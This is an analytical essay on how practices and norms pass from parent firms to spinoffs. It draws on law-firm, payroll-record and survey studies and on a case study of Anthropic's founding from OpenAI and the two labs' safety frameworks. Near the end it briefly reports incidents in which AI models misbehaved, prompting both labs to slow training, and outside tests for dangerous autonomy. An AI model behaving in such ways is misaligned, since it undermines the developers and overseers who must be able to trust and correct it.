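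Other routines on the list seem unrelated to gender. If a committee assigns work by formal rules, individual partners have less room to favour men. Heavy travel and a long wait for partnership make it harder for women to start a family and still compete for promotion. A founder who copies the old firm's travel demands is probably trying to win distant clients and survive the first few years, and may never consider how those demands affect women's careers.

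Generous maternity leave attracts women as associates, but partners deciding on promotions may hold it against those who take it. A founder who copies both the leave policy and the parent firm's way of judging people will end up with many women associates and few women partners. Phillips quotes a 1995 study by Cynthia Fuchs Epstein and colleagues, who found that "the most family-friendly firms had the worst record on partnership".

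A founder's intentions are therefore a poor guide to what the new firm inherits. Founders may bring along a routine that caused problems at their old firm even if they hope to do better, or bring a helpful one without intending to. The same could happen with oversight norms at AI labs. A founder who copies an old lab's release schedule also copies the time it allows for testing, even if they never think about testing.

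If spinoffs inherit the norm as part of other routines, those that organise their work differently from their parents should inherit less of it. Phillips tested this using leverage, the number of associates per partner, which reflects much about how a law firm runs. The more a spinoff's leverage differed from its parent's, the weaker the effect of the parent's history of women partners. This result is barely significant on a one-sided test and would not be significant on the more usual two-sided test. Even the largest difference in leverage in the sample would reduce the estimated effect by only a little over a third. The effect of the parent's history of women associates did not vary significantly with the difference in leverage.

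He also found that whether the parent had a woman partner recently mattered more than whether it had one early on. That makes sense if routines fade after the person they helped has left. But founders are also more likely to have known the recent partners, which makes it harder to separate the effect of routines from that of personal contact.

### Former associates and former partners

The parent's history mattered more when the founder had been an associate there than when the founder had been a partner. Phillips reports that, at a parent score of 0.5, the effect was stronger for former associates than for former partners, by 2.84 times for women partners and 3.31 times for women associates.

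These figures compare coefficients in his model, not promotion rates. With a score of 0.5 for women partners, the model adds 4.77 to the logarithm of the rate at which a firm gains its first woman partner if the founder was a partner, and 13.52 if the founder was an associate, a ratio of 2.84. The 13.52 includes 2.37 that the model adds for every former associate, regardless of the parent's history. Without it the ratio is 2.34. Converted literally into rates, the coefficients would mean that a firm founded by an associate gains its first woman partner more than 6,000 times as fast as one founded by a partner, which is absurd.

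The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Associates who start firms have usually worked at only one, and have rarely heard its partners debate other ways of doing things. They also have fewer clients and weaker reputations than partners, so they have good reason to look like an established firm and little time to design a different kind. Partners know more about the alternatives, and Phillips notes that most who leave do so because they disagree with how the firm operates, like many of the founders who left Fairchild.

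One of his examples is Craig Johnson, a key partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading law firm in Silicon Valley. Johnson helped found the Venture Law Group partly because he wanted to change how a firm organised its work, promoted people to partner and divided its profits. Yet press accounts noted that clients saw no change in how the firm dealt with them. Senior founders may copy as much as junior ones do, but they may concentrate on the routines that keep clients happy.

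*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002), an earlier study of the same law firms, fits this pattern less well. It divided partners into name partners, after whom the firm is named, and regular partners. Spinoffs started by name partners resembled their parents most, in leverage and in the kinds of law they practised. Spinoffs started by associates resembled their parents no more than those started by regular partners did. Phillips later used leverage to judge whether a spinoff had kept its parent's way of organising work, so on this evidence the most senior founders copied the most.

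Both findings could be right. Name partners often take clients with them, and those clients need a similar mix of lawyers. Former associates may copy the parts of the job they knew best, such as the hours, the mentoring and the treatment of part-timers, which affect who is still at the firm when the partners vote on promotions. Neither study tests this explanation.

Only partners decide on promotions, so if associates do copy more, they are copying a system whose main decisions they never made. Similarly, a junior researcher who leaves an AI lab may have run its tests but never attended a meeting where someone proposed delaying a release.

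### What 18 firms can establish

All of the results for the 134 spinoffs depend on the 18 that gained a woman partner. Each of those 18 counts as one event, and the models have about 30 variables, so there is less than one event per variable. A common rule of thumb is to have roughly ten. With so few events, a model can fit the peculiarities of individual firms, and its estimates tend to be unstable and far too large.

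The main estimate shows the problem. In the model that adds only the two histories to the controls, the coefficient on the history of women partners is 8.90. Moving from a parent that scores 0.25 to one that scores 0.75 therefore multiplies the rate by

exp(8.90 × 0.5) ≈ 86.

The standard error implies a range from about 7 to more than 1,000. The estimate for location is also suspicious, because it changed more than a well-measured effect should when Phillips added the two histories. Firms in the north of the valley, near Stanford and the venture capitalists, had a rate 87% lower than firms in the south before the change and 99.8% lower after it.

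The effect looks much smaller in the raw data. Across all yearly observations, the correlation between the parent's history of women partners and the arrival of a first woman partner is 0.10. A straight line with that correlation gives a yearly chance of about 3% for spinoffs whose parent scores 0.25 and about 6% for those whose parent scores 0.75. This rough calculation ignores every other difference between the firms, but a doubling is much more plausible than an 86-fold increase.

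For women associates, the raw correlation is only 0.02, and the harmful effect of a history of women associates appears only after statistical adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable because parents with women partners tended to have women associates as well, and the two histories have opposite effects. Still, this half of the theory depends heavily on the model's ability to separate those effects with 18 events.

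The factor of 86 also describes an unusual comparison, in which two parents differ greatly in their history of women partners but have identical histories of women associates. Suppose instead that one parent had both women partners and women associates in half of its years, and the other never had either. The coefficient on women associates is −7.41, so the rate at the first parent's spinoffs is higher by a factor of

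exp(8.90 × 0.5 − 7.41 × 0.5) ≈ 2.1.

Phillips does not publish what one would need to put a margin of error on that figure.

The comparison that includes all 421 firms shows the same pattern and has a somewhat better basis, since about 51 of them gained a woman partner. The results also held when he changed the years covered or counted a parent's women partners instead of only noting whether it had any. But these checks mostly reuse the same few firms. The evidence suggests that new firms inherit some of their parent's record with women partners, but gives little indication of how much.

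Sorting is the other main difficulty, since lawyers who favoured promoting women may have chosen firms that already did so. Phillips controlled for this with the proportions of women among the parent's partners and associates in the year the founder joined. If sorting alone explained the effect of the parent's history, these controls should have removed it, but they did not. However, founders who had joined firms with a higher proportion of women partners were quicker to have a woman partner in their own firms. Phillips takes this as a sign that some sorting occurred, although inheritance could also explain it, since these founders worked under the parent's routines from their first day.

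The control is weak because hardly any founders had joined a firm with women partners. On average, women made up 1% of the partners when the founder arrived. Lawyers might also choose a firm for its reputation or politics, which the number of women in a single year would not capture. A stronger test would compare founders who left shortly before the parent firm promoted its first woman partner with those who were still there when it did, but 18 events are too few for that.

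Promotion also depends on a firm's own strength, regardless of its parent. Phillips (2001), in *The Promotion Paradox*, found that associates at Silicon Valley law firms had the best chance of promotion at firms that were young, small, specialised or low in status, which were also the firms most likely to close. Weak firms have to offer partnership more freely than strong ones to attract good lawyers. A struggling spinoff might therefore promote its first woman partner because it needs to keep her. The 2005 models control for each firm's size, age and growth, which should capture part of this effect, but they don't control for its overall risk of failing.

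### Clients, routines and survival

The 2002 study is mainly about the survival of law partnerships in Silicon Valley. It covers all 513 that operated there from 1946 to 1996, of which 137 were spinoffs and 333 closed. Phillips argued that founders take both routines and resources, such as clients and contacts, from their old firms, and that more senior founders take more of each. These transfers should therefore improve the new firm's chances of survival and reduce the parent firm's.

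Spinoffs had a 38% lower hazard of closing in their first six years than firms with no local parent, but no clear advantage after that. Compared with spinoffs started by former associates, those started by former name partners had a 56% lower hazard and those started by former regular partners had a 46% lower hazard, though the second estimate is less certain.

The parent firm's own hazard of closing rose to about four times its previous level when someone left to start a firm. The effect then shrank by about 10% a year and took around 14 years to disappear. It was larger when a greater share of the name partners left to found firms, and when the spinoff practised the same kinds of law. Phillips controlled for other departures at each rank, so the increase reflects more than the usual harm from losing a colleague. The smallest firms, however, became less likely to close after an associate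 left to start a firm, perhaps because the two firms then sent each other work.

Phillips estimated each law firm's risk of closing from characteristics such as its size and age. Firms at greater risk were not significantly more likely to have spinoffs, which gives no support to Klepper and Thompson's prediction that the parent is already in decline when the founder leaves. But his estimate would not have detected a bad strategy at a large, well-established firm.

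Survival is poor evidence that routines pass from parent to spinoff, because a name partner who leaves with half the clients will help the new firm and hurt the old one even if no routines move. Phillips had no reliable data on clients. His later study of women partners is more informative about routines, since the clients a founder brings do not by themselves determine whom the new firm promotes.

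Two of the survival results suggest that founders carry routines, including bad ones, to their new firms. Spinoffs whose parents had recently closed had about 2.3 times the hazard of failure of other spinoffs. They may have inherited poor ways of working, though a failing firm also has fewer clients for departing lawyers to take with them.

Phillips also found that the advantage of name partners over associates depended on the parent firm's size. If the parent was ten years old and had eight lawyers, a name partner's spinoff had a hazard of failure about two-thirds lower than an associate's. If it had 32 lawyers, the advantage was gone. Phillips thinks that senior people from large firms bring procedures too elaborate for a small one, and he concludes that transfer "may occur independent of their usefulness". If he is right, founders sometimes keep a practice even when it puts them at a disadvantage,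 as they would have to for an oversight norm to survive. He can't confirm this explanation from his data, because name partners at large firms may also have relied more on colleagues who stayed behind.

### Other inherited practices and cultures

Later studies cover more companies than Phillips did, but they mostly concern practices or culture in general. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* found that about 70% of pairs made up of a start-up and an unrelated established organisation were less alike than the average start-up and its parent. The other 30% were at least as alike, so closely matched practices are common even among unrelated firms.

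Ahn and Greve found that how a parent firm's culture passed to its spinoffs depended on how coherent the culture was, meaning how well its elements fitted together. They had expected a coherent culture to pass on more strongly. A law firm that advertised generous leave and then penalised women for taking it would presumably not count as coherent, and lawyers who left to found their own firms might copy either the leave policy or the penalty. Ahn and Greve's measure comes from employees' reviews, so it may reflect how staff felt about a firm better than whom the firm promoted.

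Founders also have a history before they join the parent firm. Li and colleagues link a company's early culture to its founders' cultural heritage, the racial diversity of their birthplaces and business conditions when their careers began. A lawyer who grew up expecting to see women in charge might choose to join a firm with women partners, and controls based on the parent firm could miss this sorting.

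Inherited differences may also fade over time. In their Danish sample, Feldman and colleagues found that practices varied more among newer organisations, while established ones tended to converge on a similar set. Phillips stopped following each firm once it had a woman partner, so his results don't show whether it later made other women partners.

Founding teams can lose a norm even sooner if their members come from different firms. Ahn proposes in *Agreeing to Be Different* that such teams settle disagreements by falling back on the culture most people take for granted, especially when the founders have similar power. Founders with different backgrounds may also find it harder to work together. In Phillips's survival study, the 19 law firm spinoffs with more than one parent had about 2.4 times the hazard of failure of the others, though the estimate is only marginally significant. If Ahn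 is right, a norm that few firms share is safest when all the founders come from a firm that had it, or when the founder who cares about it has more power than the rest.

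## National employment records: inheritance or selection of founders

Phillips had only 18 promotions to study, and Klepper's sales lists left out the semiconductor spinoffs that stayed small. Researchers can avoid both problems in countries that keep linked records of workers and employers. Brazilian law, for example, requires every employer to report its workers, their occupations and their pay each year. Each worker and each firm has a permanent number, so researchers can look up where a new company's staff worked before. The records cover shops and restaurants as well as chipmakers, and they include spinoffs that closed within a year.

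### Finding founders in payroll records

Payroll records don't identify founders, so researchers have to infer who started a firm. In *Employee Spinoffs and Other Entrants*, Muendler, Rauch and Tocoian (2012) did this in two ways for companies that started in Brazil between 1995 and 2001. They defined a manager spinoff as a new firm whose best-paid director, or best-paid manager if it had no director, had worked for another firm in the same narrow industry. They defined a workforce spinoff as a new firm with at least five employees, at least a quarter of whom came from the same employer, which could be in any industry. They chose a quarter because, on average, 23% of the other staff at a manager spinoff had come from the same firm as its director or manager.

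Neither definition quite matches Klepper's. Investors may have hired the best-paid manager to carry out their own idea, and a quarter of the staff may have moved together without any of them running the new firm. Both definitions could be tested on 41,724 companies. Of these, 10,680 were manager spinoffs and 16,867 were workforce spinoffs, but only 6,312 were both. Muendler and colleagues also tried to exclude companies that the parent had set up itself, by classifying an incorporated new firm as a divestiture if it took on at least 70% of an existing plant's staff.

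The table compares spinoffs with new firms that were neither spinoffs nor divestitures. The closure figures are for firms that started in 1995 or 1996.

| | Firms with a paid director or manager | Firms with five or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| New firms, 1995–2001 | 76,497 | 331,987 |
| Share that were spinoffs | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Spinoffs closed within five years | 44.9% | 38.8% |
| Other new firms closed within five years | 55.1% | 49.5% |
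| Difference within the same industry and entry year | 9.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Difference after controls for size and for staff's earlier jobs and pay | 6.2 points | 6.3 points |

Spinoffs were also larger at entry, but as the last row shows, size does not account for most of their advantage.

Some of the firms that closed had not failed. Muendler and colleagues counted a closing firm as absorbed if another company took on at least 70% of its workforce. Spinoffs were more likely than other new firms to end this way, so counting every closure as a failure understates their advantage. In Sweden, Andersson and Xiao followed new firms for up to 18 years and found that established companies rarely bought them. The firms that these companies did buy were much more likely than other new firms to be high-technology spinoffs.

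### Survival in Denmark, Sweden and Germany

Eriksson and Kuhn (2004), in *Firm Spin-offs in Denmark 1981-2000*, studied new firms with two to ten employees across the whole Danish private sector. They counted a firm as a spinoff if at least half of its staff came from the same workplace. Spinoffs were less likely to close than other small new firms, even after controls for many characteristics of the firms and their employees.

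The difference in hazard shrank as the firms aged. Eriksson and Kuhn attribute most of this change to weak firms closing first, rather than to other startups learning what the spinoffs already knew. Suppose that strong firms have a 10% chance of closing each year and weak ones a 40% chance. If 80% of spinoffs and 50% of other startups are strong, the yearly closure rates begin at 16% and 25%. By the fourth year most of the weak firms have closed, and the rates are about 12% and 17%. The difference has nearly halved, although no firm has improved. This could also help explain why Phillips's law firm spinoffs had a clear advantage only in their first six years.

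Eriksson and Kuhn also found that poor performance by the parent was one of the main reasons groups of employees left to start firms. This finding is hard to reconcile with Klepper's heredity model, in which strong firms have more spinoffs. It fits better with his later theory of disagreements, in which the parent is already weakening when the founder leaves.

Andersson and Klepper (2013), in *Characteristics and performance of new firms and spinoffs in Sweden*, followed new Swedish firms over a decade and again found that spinoffs did better than other new firms. Spinoffs from larger parents also added employees faster. Founders may learn more at large companies, but selection could also explain this. Hvide (2009), as described by Muendler and colleagues, argues that a small firm can recognise an employee's good idea and reward it, while a large one can only offer a higher wage. On this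 account, the employees with the best ideas leave large firms, and their companies grow faster whether or not the old employer taught them anything.

The economist Claus Schnabel and his co-authors found that spinoffs in Germany were less likely to close than other startups, but that those in the parent's industry did no better than those in other industries. If founders benefited mainly from knowing how to make and sell a particular product, those who stayed in the industry should have had an advantage. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from things that are useful in any business, such as colleagues who already know how to work together.

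### Do good firms teach their founders?

Researchers can check whether able people simply gather at good firms by comparing new firms whose staff had earned similar pay in their previous jobs, since employers tend to pay able people more. Muendler and colleagues averaged the earlier pay of all the staff they could trace, including the founder if the founder was on the payroll. Controlling for this average hardly changed the spinoffs' advantage.

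They then divided earlier pay into three parts. The first reflects the worker's own education, experience, occupation and gender, the second reflects how far the previous employer paid above or below the usual rate for such workers, and the third is the remainder. Among new firms with five or more employees, those where the personal part of earlier pay was twice as high were about 8 percentage points less likely to close within five years, while those where the employer's part was twice as high were about 1.3 points more likely to close.

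The result for the employer's part of pay fits neither explanation well. That part includes any ability that the employer's workforce shared but the records don't show. If high-paying firms had attracted able people who went on to found good companies, or had taught their staff more, the companies founded by their former staff should have lasted longer. Muendler and colleagues suggest that competing against high-wage companies may have made it harder for new firms to survive. Another possibility is that, as in Franco and Filson's model, people accept low pay at the firms where they can learn most. If that happens often, pay is a poor measure of both learning and ability.

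*The who, why, and how of spinoffs* (Dahl and Sorenson, 2014) examines the founders more directly. In 2008, Statistics Denmark sent a survey to all 4,586 people who had founded their first company in 2004. It linked the 1,446 replies to its employment records, and Dahl and Sorenson used 1,361 of those replies. They counted a company as a spinoff if its founder had worked in the same industry at any time since 1980, a much looser rule than Klepper's.

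On average, the spinoff founders had 6.5 years of experience in the industry, and their companies failed at a rate 38% below that of companies whose founders were new to it. The more experience founders had, the larger the advantage. In the simplest model, a founder with y years of experience has a failure rate of

(1 + y)^−0.235

times the rate for a founder with none. Two years of experience reduce the rate by 23%, and ten years reduce it by 43%. Dahl and Sorenson see this as evidence of learning. If spinoff founders were just abler people, they argue, the advantage should be about the same after one year in the industry as after ten. But people who are bad at a trade tend to leave it. Those still in an industry after ten years are therefore a more select group than those who have been there for one, so the pattern could arise even if nobody learned anything.

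They then looked for other differences that might explain the advantage. Spinoff founders were less likely to have started a company because they had lost a job, which is a sign of selection. They hired people with more work experience and more often worked through holidays. Controlling for these and a few other differences reduced the advantage from 38% to about 25%, so roughly a third of the original advantage seems to come from something other than what founders had learned about the industry.

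The estimate for holiday work is doubtful, though, because the survey asked in 2008 about the previous five years. Founders whose companies had closed in 2005 had spent much of that time doing something else, so they had less chance to give up holidays for their company. Part of the link between holiday work and survival may therefore exist because survival led to more holiday work.

The remaining advantage was concentrated in growing industries. In the model, a founder with average experience has a failure rate 56% lower than a newcomer's in a growing industry but only 10% lower in a stable one. Dahl and Sorenson think industry knowledge may be most valuable before important innovations have spread to every firm. This would help explain why spinoffs did so well in the early years of cars and disk drives.

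Two of Dahl and Sorenson's other findings conflict with Klepper's work. Companies whose founders came from more profitable firms did not last longer, and if anything closed slightly sooner. Dahl and Sorenson conclude that how long founders had worked in an industry mattered, but which firm they had worked for did not. That would seriously undermine the idea that spinoffs inherit competence from good parents, but the estimate combines founders who stayed in their industry with founders who changed industries and so had less reason to copy their old employer. A test restricted to spinoffs would be more convincing.

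They also found that few founders said disagreements with colleagues or managers were an important reason for starting their company, and spinoff founders rated them no higher than other founders did. Most of the Danish companies were ordinary service businesses, so this doesn't refute the accounts of Fairchild or Olds, but it suggests that quarrels are more typical of famous spinoffs than of spinoffs in general.

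### Founders whose employer was closing

When a firm closes, all its employees have to leave, including those who would never have resigned to start a company. Researchers call a spinoff "pushed" if its parent closed and "pulled" if the parent stayed open. If spinoffs do well only because exceptional people choose to leave good jobs, pushed spinoffs should have little advantage.

Most studies find that pulled spinoffs last longer. The Swedish spinoffs did best if the parent stayed in business. In Germany, pulled spinoffs had the lowest hazard of closing, followed by pushed spinoffs and then other startups. The difference between pulled and pushed spinoffs was largest in the first three years.

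Pulled spinoffs also did better in the Danish studies, but the findings on pushed spinoffs conflict. According to Muendler and colleagues, Eriksson and Kuhn found that spinoffs of dying firms survived at least as well as other startups. *Are You Experienced?* (Dahl and Reichstein 2007) found that these spinoffs did worse than other startups. Both studies used records from much the same years. Dahl and Reichstein included every startup with at least one employee, while Eriksson and Kuhn required a group from the same workplace, so the pushed spinoffs in their data had kept at least part of a team together.

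Unfortunately, several explanations predict that pulled spinoffs will do better. Cabral and Wang proposed in 2008 that people who leave a healthy firm do so because they have a talent for business, while everyone tries to leave a failing one. Inheritance would also favor pulled spinoffs, since a firm that is closing probably had worse routines to pass on. A surviving parent can also keep helping its spinoff, as Cabral and colleagues suspected in the car industry.

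Comparing pushed spinoffs with ordinary startups is more informative. The German result suggests that the founder's decision to leave a good job is not the whole reason spinoffs last, but Dahl and Reichstein's result points the other way. Even a clear answer would leave sorting unresolved, because the people forced out by a closure had still chosen that employer, and most of them presumably look for another job instead of starting a company. A better test would use firms that closed for reasons unrelated to how well they worked, such as the death of an owner. If founders from well-run firms still did better than those from badly run ones, and the two groups had similar records before they joined, learning would be much harder to dismiss.

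*What Explains the Survival Gap of Pushed and Pulled Corporate Spin-offs?* (2015) reports that, contrary to the usual pattern, pushed spinoffs lasted longer than pulled ones before any controls, mostly because they began with more human capital (the skills and experience of their people). A closure may help founders recruit good colleagues who would otherwise have kept their jobs.

### Colleagues who leave together

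A closure could even release the whole team that Furlan and Grandinetti think some routines require. Most founders take far fewer people. At the Brazilian average of 23%, a manager whose new firm has ten other employees brings two or three of them from the old firm. Two or three people may be enough to pass on how a small group divides its work, but probably not a procedure that needed people from four departments.

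Evidence is mixed on whether startups benefit when founders bring more of their former colleagues. Timmermans (2010) studied the question using Danish records in *The Effect of Previous Co-Worker Experience*. Dahl and Sorenson report that in later work he found significantly higher survival among startups whose employees had worked together for longer. In Dahl and Sorenson's own survey, spinoff founders hired more former colleagues than other founders did, but the number hired had no detectable effect on survival. Fewer than half of the founders answered that question, so the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit.

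Brazil's workforce spinoffs by definition involve a group, while its manager spinoffs need only one person, yet both had an advantage of about 6 points after controls. Moving as a group therefore doesn't appear to help much more than having an experienced manager. The comparison is weak because many manager spinoffs also brought a group, and because companies with fewer than five employees could count only as manager spinoffs.

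None of these studies can separate the effect of shared routines from the other benefits of hiring former colleagues. Founders know which of their old workmates are good, and people who like each other may be slower to quit. To isolate the effect of routines, a researcher could compare former teammates with equally skilled people from different parts of the same company.

### Non-compete agreements and trade secrets

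The law also affects who becomes a founder. A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. This makes it harder to found a spinoff, because the founder may have to wait, move to another state or risk a lawsuit.

In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, the companies they could found are worth between zero and $1 million, spread evenly across that range. If leaving costs each employee $400,000, 60 will leave, and their companies will be worth $700,000 on average. If a strict non-compete raises the cost to $600,000, only 40 will leave, but the average will rise to $800,000. The spinoffs look better even though their founders learned nothing more from the parent.

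*Screening Spinouts?* (2018), by Evan Starr, Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara, compares American states that enforce non-competes more and less strictly. In the stricter states, people founded fewer companies in their employer's industry, but those companies started larger and were more likely to survive their first years. There was no such effect on startups in other industries, which non-competes seldom restrict. Spinoffs were therefore better on average where leaving an employer was harder, which is evidence that selection at entry affects their quality. This selection can't explain the success of Silicon Valley's spinoffs, however, because California refuses to enforce non-competes, which should make it easier for weaker founders to start companies there.

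A non-compete tends to deter would-be founders who expect to gain little, so it is a poor way to select founders for their norms. Someone who wants to start a firm because their employer is careless, and who expects to earn less by being careful, would be among the first to give up.

Trade-secret law restricts what founders may use, even in California. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Founders can use their general skills and experience but not the old firm's confidential designs or source code, so habits and judgement are probably a larger part of what they bring. Muendler and colleagues note that most Brazilian spinoffs were outside high technology and that founders brought many of their staff. They conclude that tacit knowledge, or knowledge that is hard to control by contract, is important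 to most spinoffs.

A founder is free to bring the idea of testing every product before release, and to copy whatever the parent has published about its methods. The parent may own the unpublished test materials and the software that runs them, in which case the new firm has to build its own. That takes time and money that a small company may prefer to spend on the product.

### From survival to practices

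In both the Brazilian and Danish studies, spinoffs were more likely to survive than other new firms, by roughly ten percentage points over the first four or five years before any controls. That figure is based on far more companies than Klepper's or Phillips's results. It is still uncertain how much of the advantage comes from what founders learned at the parent, and a company's survival is almost no evidence of how it treats its staff or checks its work.

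*Falling Not Far from the Tree* goes further by adding a survey of practices to the Danish records. It found modest extra overlap between spinoffs and their parents, which is the best evidence from a national sample that practices move with founders. Founders were also more likely to bring a practice if it was clear how it produced its results. That is discouraging for oversight norms, because when a check works, the result is often that no accident happens, and a founder may reasonably wonder whether the check was needed.

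The practices in the Danish surveys concern strategy and staff management, so Feldman and colleagues' findings about founders who had disagreed with their employer don't show what happens after a quarrel over safety. Founders also have some choice over what their firm inherits. Howard (2012) points out in *Organizational Genealogy* that a new firm, unlike an animal, "has the power to choose its own genes", and that researchers had not yet worked out exactly what passes from parent to spinoff.

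Employment records could still test one norm much better. The Brazilian records include each worker's gender and occupation, so a researcher could repeat Phillips's study with thousands of spinoffs instead of 134. That should be enough spinoffs to compare founders who left just before the parent appointed its first woman director with those who left just after. Oversight norms would need new data, because an occupation code doesn't record whether an engineer can delay a product. A survey like the Danish one could ask founders who had that power at their old firm, who has it at the new one, and when anyone last used it.

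## Anthropic as a spinoff of OpenAI

Nobody has surveyed AI founders about who could stop a release at their old lab and who can at their new one, so the closest evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic. Its founders came from one parent, OpenAI, and both companies have published and dated many of their practices. We can therefore check which practices the founders already followed at OpenAI and which came later.

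### Who left OpenAI, and why

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever. A "handful" of colleagues were planning a new project with him.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, lists seven co-founders. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark its policy director. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Chris Olah had run a team that studied what happens inside neural networks, and Sam McCandlish had led research on how models improve with size. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, had consulted for OpenAI on the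 same question. Few founding teams in the older industries included so many senior people from the parent. The closest is probably the group that followed Sporck from Fairchild to National.

OpenAI gave no hint of a quarrel in 2020. It expected the new project to "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei told colleagues they all shared the goal of safe AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looked forward to working with the new company.

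Amodei's later explanations are less friendly. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model. According to The Decoder, he said he left because he had lost faith in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). He has also denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its move into selling products, since he had led the work on GPT-3, the first model OpenAI sold.

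Both accounts come from interested parties. Companies rarely announce that a senior employee distrusts the chief executive, and Amodei now competes with OpenAI for customers and staff. But nobody on either side has described a dispute over how to build or test models. The forecast about products was wrong. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's count (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

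### What the founders kept and what they changed

If Klepper and Thompson's theory of disagreements applies to Anthropic, we would expect founders who fell out with their employer over trust to have kept most of the employer's practices but changed who controlled the company. The dates roughly fit the theory.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 2017; language models from 2019 | April 2022 |
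| Holding back a new model | GPT-2, 2019 | First Claude model, 2022 |
| Publishing an assessment of a model's risks | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude 2, July 2023 |
| Public benefit corporation | October 2025 | 2021 |
| Overseers without a financial stake | Most of the nonprofit's board, 2019 | Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 |
| Outside tests for dangerous autonomy | Early 2023 | Early 2023 |
| Safety framework | December 2023 | September 2023 |

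In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper that showed the method working on games and simulated robots, and a 2019 paper that applied it to language models. Anthropic published its own version a year after its founding. The founders plainly brought the method with them. But it also makes a chatbot much more useful, so they would probably have kept it even if they had cared only about sales, as with the V-8 engine that the Lelands took from Cadillac to Lincoln.

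Holding back a model is a better test, because it means giving up sales. OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model only in November, after watching for misuse. Clark co-wrote its report on that decision. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took most of the new market, while Claude did not go on general sale until March 2023. Anthropic's delay is the clearest sign that its founders brought an oversight norm with them from OpenAI. The norm did not distinguish the two companies, though, since OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, also in March 2023.

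Anthropic's founders chose a different legal form from OpenAI's. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and from 2019 its board controlled a business that capped investors' returns. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it started, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

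Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust two years later. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and through a special class of shares they can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit board had already given disinterested people power over an AI company, so Anthropic's founders may have redesigned a structure they knew.

OpenAI's governance structure failed its hardest test in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Anthropic's staff and founders have formal power. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which do not include the Trust's choice of directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to jointly overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate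 governance than one for AI safety.

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Earlier that year, it had pointed out that Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already used that form. Anyone who compared OpenAI and Anthropic only in 2026 could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had inherited the form from OpenAI, when OpenAI had adopted it after Anthropic did.

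### Which way safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Neither company had such a framework in 2021, when Anthropic was founded, so Anthropic's founders cannot have inherited one from OpenAI.

Both documents tie each level of danger to particular safeguards. Anthropic used "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI scored its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored critical.

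Amodei (2026) presents a theory of how such practices reach rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His claim is hard to check because he names no company or practice, but competition for a small group of researchers could well have this effect.

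OpenAI had other reasons to act that autumn. In July, it and Anthropic had both made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. On October 26, six days before the summit and five weeks after Anthropic released the first version of its policy, OpenAI announced a preparedness team and said it was working on a policy.

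The two companies also shared an adviser. ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, had tested both GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous autonomy in early 2023, and it helped Anthropic with its policy. It grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and written the human-feedback papers with Amodei. Former colleagues therefore exchanged ideas about testing outside the two companies as well as between them.

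OpenAI would probably have published a framework by early 2024 even without Anthropic's example. That example may have influenced the design, but OpenAI's framework uses a different scale and includes persuasion, which suggests that OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic's text.

More recent practices are even harder to trace to either company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Google and Meta did not spin off from another AI company, so inheritance from a parent firm cannot explain their participation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Two companies that have the same kind of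 accident in the same months may well respond alike without either having learned from the other.

### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and its own record of the changes shows what happened to the norm once the company had to follow it.

When version 2.0 of the policy took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic admitted several lapses under the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, and in one area the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. The admission suggests that people inside the company were checking its practice against the written policy. But Anthropic also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility, and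 it extended the interval between tests to six months.

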